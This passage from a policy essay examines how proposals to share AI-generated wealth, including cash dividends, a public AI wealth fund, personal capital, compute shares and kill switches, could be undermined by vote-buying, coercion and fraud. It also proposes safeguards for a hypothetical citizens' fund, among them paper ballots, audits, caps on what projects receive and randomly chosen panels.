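An experiment with education employees in Afghanistan suggests one reason. Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, asked them to report absent colleagues. When the reports could lead to penalties, a reward reduced reporting from 15 to 10 per cent. When the employees knew that the government would not see the reports, the reward raised reporting from 6 to 12 per cent. People seem reluctant to take money for harming a colleague. A reward might therefore work better if the law protected sellers and punished only buyers, but the Moldovan result for political groups gives reason to doubt this.

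The fund could begin by asking for reports. In Colombia, Facebook adverts encouraged more than 4 million potential voters to report electoral irregularities. Reports increased sharply, irregularities fell, and candidates who depended on them lost votes.

If the fund does try out rewards for reports, it should pay only when bank records, messages or other witnesses support the report. Otherwise a rival project could pay people to accuse the clinic, and because Ana's choice is secret, the fund couldn't use it to confirm the accusation or clear the clinic's director.

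## What this means for proposals to share AI wealth and power

Ana's fund gives each adult a budget to direct and a vote for the board. Politicians, AI companies and researchers have proposed other ways to share the wealth from AI, and many of them would leave each person with less to decide. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank such proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, meaning the companies, machines and other assets that produce income. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is here AI that could take over most human work. Their ranking also helps to show what a buyer could get from each person:

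| What people receive | What each person decides | What a buyer could get from one person |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | How to spend it | The money |
| A payment from a collective fund | How to spend the payment | The money, but no control of the fund |
| Personal capital | When to sell, and perhaps how to vote the shares | The shares, a claim on them or their votes |
| Computing power | Whether to use it, sell it or give it away | The computing power or its results |
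| A switch that controls machines | Whether the machines run | The power to stop them or keep them running |

### Cash

The largest payments appear in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American government pays out most of the fees from permits for computing power and robots as a Citizen's Dividend. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance of something like the plan happening.

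Alex Bores proposed a more conditional payment while running for Congress in New York. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* describes payments that would begin only if AI displaced many workers. The money would come from a tax on AI use, public shares in AI companies and changes to the tax code. Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026), so Bores will not take the plan to Congress himself.

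Giving people cash removes the usual reason to sell a choice. Ana might direct $1,000 to the clinic if a buyer paid her $100, but she would not hand over $1,000 of her own money for $100.

Threats still work. If Ana's brother-in-law demands her payment, he needs no proof of how she chose, because he can count the money. A payment of $1 million a year would make such threats far more tempting, since someone who controlled ten people's dividends would collect $10 million every year.

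People could also still commit fraud with whole accounts. Plan A would send an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, and Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues separately for a global dividend. Either scheme would need a way to stop people from collecting twice. Sellers have offered World ID accounts for $30 or less, and an account that received $1,200 a year would be worth much more to a puppeteer.

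### Collective funds

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, including a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other firms that use AI (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In July, Moon (2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to an American public fund (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI is also paying for outside research, including a comparison of several kinds of shared ownership, with results due in 2027 (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

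In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies give new shares to a public fund until it held 50 per cent of each company. A summary of the bill puts the fund's initial value at about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each person just over $1,000, though Congress could also spend the money on services such as health care and housing. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and reported that President Trump had also spoken of giving the public stakes in AI companies.

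The bill is meant to share power as well as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the government to use its shares and board seats to block decisions that harm people. Under the bill, however, seven commissioners would cast all the fund's votes, rather than individual citizens. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders.

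A buyer would therefore have no reason to approach Ana. If the commissioners decide by majority, he needs only four of them, and their decisions would affect companies worth trillions of dollars. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, bars commissioners from owning shares in the AI companies it covers. They also may not have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job or payment from one for five years afterwards. The last rule would stop a company from promising a commissioner a well-paid job later, but it doesn't mention investment firms that own shares in the company and could make the same promise.

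The bill's rules on publicity are weaker. At least every three months, the commission would have to publish how it voted at each company, but not how each commissioner voted. The public might not know whom to blame for a bad decision, while a corrupt commissioner could still show a buyer the minutes. Dal Bó's argument for making representatives vote publicly also holds only if the people watching can punish them. Citizens could not vote these commissioners out, and during their five-year terms the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Publishing each commissioner's votes would help prosecutors and journalists, but citizens would need some way to act on what they learned, such as a vote on whether each commissioner should serve a second term.

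The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Corruption was their most common concern about an AI wealth fund, named by 49 per cent. When asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people. The respondents were mostly young internet users, so they do not represent the world's population.

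They also preferred a small expert team for a new fund and a large representative council for one that operated worldwide. But a larger council may not be much harder to corrupt. Louis-Sidois and Musolff showed that the cost of buying a committee grows more slowly than its size.

### Personal capital

Universal basic capital would give people investments of their own instead of a regular income. Gardels writes in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* that Altman has moved towards this idea and now talks about giving everyone an ownership share in what AI creates. Gardels would begin with an existing American programme that puts $1,000 into investment accounts for children, and pay for more deposits with a levy on large technology companies.

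Gardels also describes a plan for adults. Large public companies would give a public fund shares worth 2 per cent of their value each year. Every adult who votes in elections would receive an account that tracks the stock market and have to leave the money there for at least 20 years.

An account that follows the market is safer than a bundle of shares in one respect, because the fund would own the shares and Ana would presumably have no company votes to sell. The 20-year limit would also stop her from selling the account in a bad month, and stop a relative from forcing her to. But she could still promise the money to someone in advance.

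The voting condition creates a new problem because it gives people a receipt for taking part, though not for how they voted. To enforce the condition, officials would need a list of who had voted, and anyone who could make a person open the app could tell from the contents of her account whether she had.

Making the savings conditional on voting would make it more expensive to pay people to stay home. If missing an election costs a voter $500 in savings, a buyer who could once have paid her $20 to stay home would have to pay about $520. But a relative who takes her identity card on election day could now deprive her of those savings as well as her vote. The condition would also bring in many people who don't care who wins, and their votes are the cheapest to buy if they vote by post, where a buyer can watch. The United States would probably have to change its law too, since it bans paying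 people to vote. Giving every adult an account without the condition would share the same wealth and avoid these problems.

### Shares of computing power

Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of the computing power behind a future AI model. TechSpot reports that people could use their share, resell it or donate it, for example to cancer research, but that Altman gave no further details. Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* proposes making computing power a public utility, with a basic allocation for citizens and organisations.

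If people may resell their share of computing power, it works much like cash. They can compare offers and get close to the market price, and nobody needs a secret deal. But if most people sell, the computing power ends up with whoever can pay most, so the scheme would spread money but not control over AI.

A ban on resale would be very hard to enforce. A buyer could give Ana a difficult computation that would use up her whole allocation, then pay her when she sent back the answer. The answer would prove she had done the work. No voting system could remove this receipt, because it is what the buyer wants. Donations would carry the same risk as Ana's directed budget, since a sham research project could pay people to donate to it.

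### Shareholder votes and kill switches

Trammell and Ho note that personal capital could include voting shares, so that citizens would control companies directly. Suppose 250 million adults each held an equal number of votes in an AI company. One person's votes would almost never change the result, so many people would sell them cheaply. At $5 per person, a buyer could rent a tenth of the votes for $125 million. If the company were worth $1 trillion, buying a tenth of it would cost $100 billion. The gap resembles the one at Arbitrum, where LobbyFi sold votes for a small fraction of what the tokens were worth.

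Secret ballots would make these votes harder to buy, but would not protect people who had handed their votes to an investment manager or an AI agent. A company with 250 million small owners would probably depend on such delegates. The delegates should vote in public and each represent only a limited number of people, as in Ana's fund.

Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. They call the idea possibly cartoonish and warn of immense risks if governments built it badly. They include it to show what direct control over capital would mean at its most extreme.

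A kill switch would be the easiest of these powers to extort. Everyone can see whether a machine has stopped, so a coercer knows at once whether the switch's owner obeyed. He also doesn't need to coerce a majority, since one person can stop a machine alone. The owner could also extort others, for example by demanding money from a hospital to leave its equipment running.

Shared switches would reduce these risks. For example, 1,000 people could jointly control a group of machines, and stopping the machines could require at least 600 of them to vote for it in secret. The operator would see that the machines had stopped but not who had voted for it. To keep them running, he would have to win over 401 people, and he couldn't check whether any of them had done as he asked. However, this replaces individual control with an election, which needs private voting and an honest count like any other.

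### Whether cash leaves people too weak

The case for giving people more than cash starts from what happened after the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Ho say employers needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities, and these workers could organise and strike. This may be part of why democracy and the welfare state grew. If robots do all the work, people lose the power to strike, and a government could cut their payments without losing anything it needs. Huang and Manning add that governments depend on citizens for taxes. Once the government mostly hands out money, citizens depend on it instead, and the people who own the AI may be powerful enough to avoid tax.

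Trammell and Ho also give the opposing argument. Rich countries have long paid pensions and disability benefits to many people whose work has little market value, and these payments need not stop. People who distrusted the government could also use their cash to buy shares.

One of their reasons for handing out capital anyway is that spreading control widely protects everyone, including people who own little. If so, that is also a reason to expect people to sell their control too cheaply. Ana has little to lose by selling her share of control when most of its benefit goes to other people, just as she has little to lose by selling her board vote. A scheme that gives people control for the public's protection therefore has to stop them from transferring it and hide how they use it, and ordinary shares do neither.

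Cash can also give people political power, because a secure income makes it easier to disobey. Chilean landlords controlled their workers' votes partly because they could evict a family at any time. A family with $1,000 a month from another source would have found it easier to leave. But this works only if officials can't stop payments to people who cause trouble. If they can, the government has the same kind of control that the landlords had, over far more people.

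The payment's design therefore matters as much as its size. Bores's plan helps here because, as Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* explains, payments would begin when measures such as employment and wages crossed set thresholds, not when politicians chose. Courts should be able to enforce each person's right to be paid, and nobody should lose that right because of how or whether they voted.

The best combination is probably an unconditional payment and a secret vote on who manages the shared capital. The vote gives people some control over the source of their income. Unlike a personal kill switch or a directed budget, it produces no visible result that a buyer could pay one person for. This combination protects people less than Trammell and Ho's extreme case, because a government that stopped holding honest elections could take both the vote and the money. But personal switches might not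 help then either, since such a government could force their owners to hand them over.

### What happens to benefits that people may not sell

Some programmes already give people money they may use only in certain ways. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between cash and capital to the older choice between cash and food stamps, the former name for American food benefits.

US food benefits have a long-standing black market. A dishonest shop charges a customer's benefit card $100 for groceries she never takes, gives her perhaps $50 and collects $100 from the government. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that shops bought about 3.8 per cent of all benefits this way in 1993, but only about 1 per cent between 2002 and 2005. In between, states replaced paper coupons with electronic cards, which record every sale and help investigators find suspicious shops. The estimate later rose to about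 1.5 per cent for 2012 to 2014. It leaves out private deals between individuals.

These rates are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about Ana's directed budget. Most people who receive food benefits need the food, so $100 of groceries is worth much more to them than $50 in cash. Ana gets only a tiny part of the benefit when she gives $1,000 to the library, so a much smaller bribe would tempt her. The investigators' focus on shops is a more useful lesson. Thousands of shops are easier to monitor than millions of customers, and the shops make most of the profit.

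Seattle's democracy vouchers are closer to a directed budget. Since 2017 the city has given each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to pass on to candidates for city office. Buying or selling a voucher is a crime. Candidates must first show real support by collecting a number of small donations, and must accept spending limits.

Seattle also publishes who gave vouchers to which candidate, so a buyer can easily check that he got what he paid for. Cities publish ordinary campaign donations because a large donor may expect favours in return, but that reason is weaker when everyone has the same $100 of public money to give. A fund like Ana's could let auditors check the vouchers and publish only each candidate's total. Seattle's experience can't show how safe a larger scheme would be, because Ana controls ten times as much money and her fund supports projects that may be much harder to inspect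 than an election campaign.

Laws can also bar people from selling future payments. Americans may not borrow against their Social Security pensions, and Trammell and Ho suggest that governments could apply similar limits to a basic income. People can still make such a deal, but it is unenforceable, so a lender who pays in advance has to trust the borrower.

Whether people can hand over their credentials would matter a great deal for an account that stays locked for 20 years. Suppose Ana's account will be worth $50,000 at the end, and a lender offers her $1,000 today if she promises him all of it. If she keeps the promise, he earns about 22 per cent a year. If courts refuse to enforce the promise, he has to rely on her for 20 years, and few lenders would take that risk. But he wouldn't need a court if he held her credential and could receive the money himself. The account should therefore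 pay out only to a bank account in her own name, after she has confirmed the payment in person.

### Remedies that need no cryptography

Paying people in cash and banning the sale of future payments are two ways to protect them without encryption. Limits on recipients, delays and randomly chosen panels can help with decisions that cash can't replace.

A cap on what each project may receive limits how many budgets its owner would want to buy. If no project can receive more than $2 million, the owner of a sham project has no use for more than 2,000 budgets of $1,000. He may register five projects under different names, so the cap has to cover everyone with a financial interest in them. Paying projects only for costs they can prove is a stronger measure. A clinic that must show wage records and invoices for everything it spends has no spare money to give Ana, unless its director forges the records.

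Delays add little to the cost of a bribe. If the clinic's director pays Ana $100 and waits six months for her $1,000, the wait costs him $5 at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. But auditors can use the time to find the kickback and stop the $1,000 payment. If a shared kill switch waited two days before stopping the machines, people who had voted under threat would have a chance to change their votes in private.

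Randomly chosen citizens can make some decisions instead of the whole population. Suppose the fund picks 500 of its ten million adults to decide whether a project should stay on the approved list. Before the draw, each adult has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being picked, so bribing people in advance would waste nearly all the money. After the draw, a vote buyer has little time if the panel meets within a few days, and he can't check how members vote if they use paper ballots in private.

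But a panel is small, and each member has real power. If the names leak, a buyer could offer all 500 members $10,000 each. That would total $5 million, which might be worthwhile for a decision about hundreds of millions of dollars. Somebody also has to run the draw honestly, and outsiders must be able to check that they did.

A panel may also get a close question wrong by chance. If 51 per cent of the public supports one side, a random panel of 500 will fail to give that side a majority roughly one time in three. Panels are therefore a poor substitute for a close election, but they suit questions where members can study evidence, such as whether a clinic exists and treats patients.

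Giving each group of accounts a single vote, as Idena did, is the least promising of these remedies for a public scheme, because someone who wants votes would not declare the group.

### Auditing the example fund

The two parts of Ana's fund fail in different ways. The directed budget is weaker because a recipient can profit from buying just one person's choice. Encryption can hide Ana's choice, but a project that receives more than it needs can always afford to share some of the money with her.

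The most useful change is to make the budget smaller and pay the rest in cash. Suppose each adult receives $800 in cash and directs $200. The seller in the earlier example wanted $100 for her trouble and $100 for the risk of a fine, so the clinic's director would have to pay $200 to receive $200. If sellers accepted $20 for their trouble because the budget was smaller, he would still pay $120 and gain only $80, compared with $800 when each adult directed the full $1,000.

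This change would cut funding for public projects from $10 billion to $2 billion a year, and few people would make up the difference with their own money. If the country created the fund mainly to pay for clinics and libraries, it should give them most of the money through its ordinary budget. If it created the fund to share wealth, cash does this better. In either case, $200 a person is enough to show which projects people value.

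The fund should also change how it handles the part that people still direct:

- **Pay for proven costs.** Projects should receive most of their money after they have shown what they spent, and the last part only after an audit. This takes away the spare money that pays for kickbacks.
- **Return unused budgets to everyone equally.** If everyone gets an equal share of the unused money in cash, Ana's brother-in-law gains almost nothing by ordering a rival's supporters not to choose.
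- **Publish one set of totals a year and no names.** Recipients can't then recognise Ana's choice from its timing or its amount.
- **Keep the private office visits.** One participant in 20, picked at random, should confirm or change their choices in person. The others should be allowed to do so if they want to.

With these rules, the fund could use repeat voting with a paper option. Kiosks that print fake credentials would protect people better, but with only $200 at stake per person, the fund may reasonably decide they cost too much.

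Receipts are the main danger in the board vote, because a buyer who can verify votes needs only $800,000 to reverse a close election. Paper ballots in polling booths would remove nearly all receipts, and the fund could hold its vote alongside a national election. Buyers could still pay people to turn out, and voters could still film themselves voting, so the fund should also make control of the board less valuable.

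Parliament should set the cash payment by law, so that the board can't touch it. The board would then oversee $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and steering 1 per cent of that to a buyer's projects would bring him $20 million instead of $100 million. This is still far more than $800,000. Two further limits would help:

- **Elect no more than two of the five members at a time.** A buyer would then have to win at least two elections, years apart, to control a majority. Each one gives sellers another chance to report him.
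- **Let a random panel review large changes to the approved list.** A buyer who had captured the board would also have to win over hundreds of people whose names he didn't know in advance.

Board members should continue to vote in public, and participants should be able to remove them through a special election. The threshold for calling one must be high enough that a losing slate can't force a new vote every year.

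These changes leave Ana with one problem that gets worse as the cash payment grows. Her brother-in-law can no longer gain much from her $200 budget, and he can't follow her into the polling booth, but he can still demand her $800. No voting method can stop him from doing that, but the fund can pay the money into an account in her name alone, let her move the payments to a different account during a private visit to its office, and make sure staff there know how to help someone being threatened at home.
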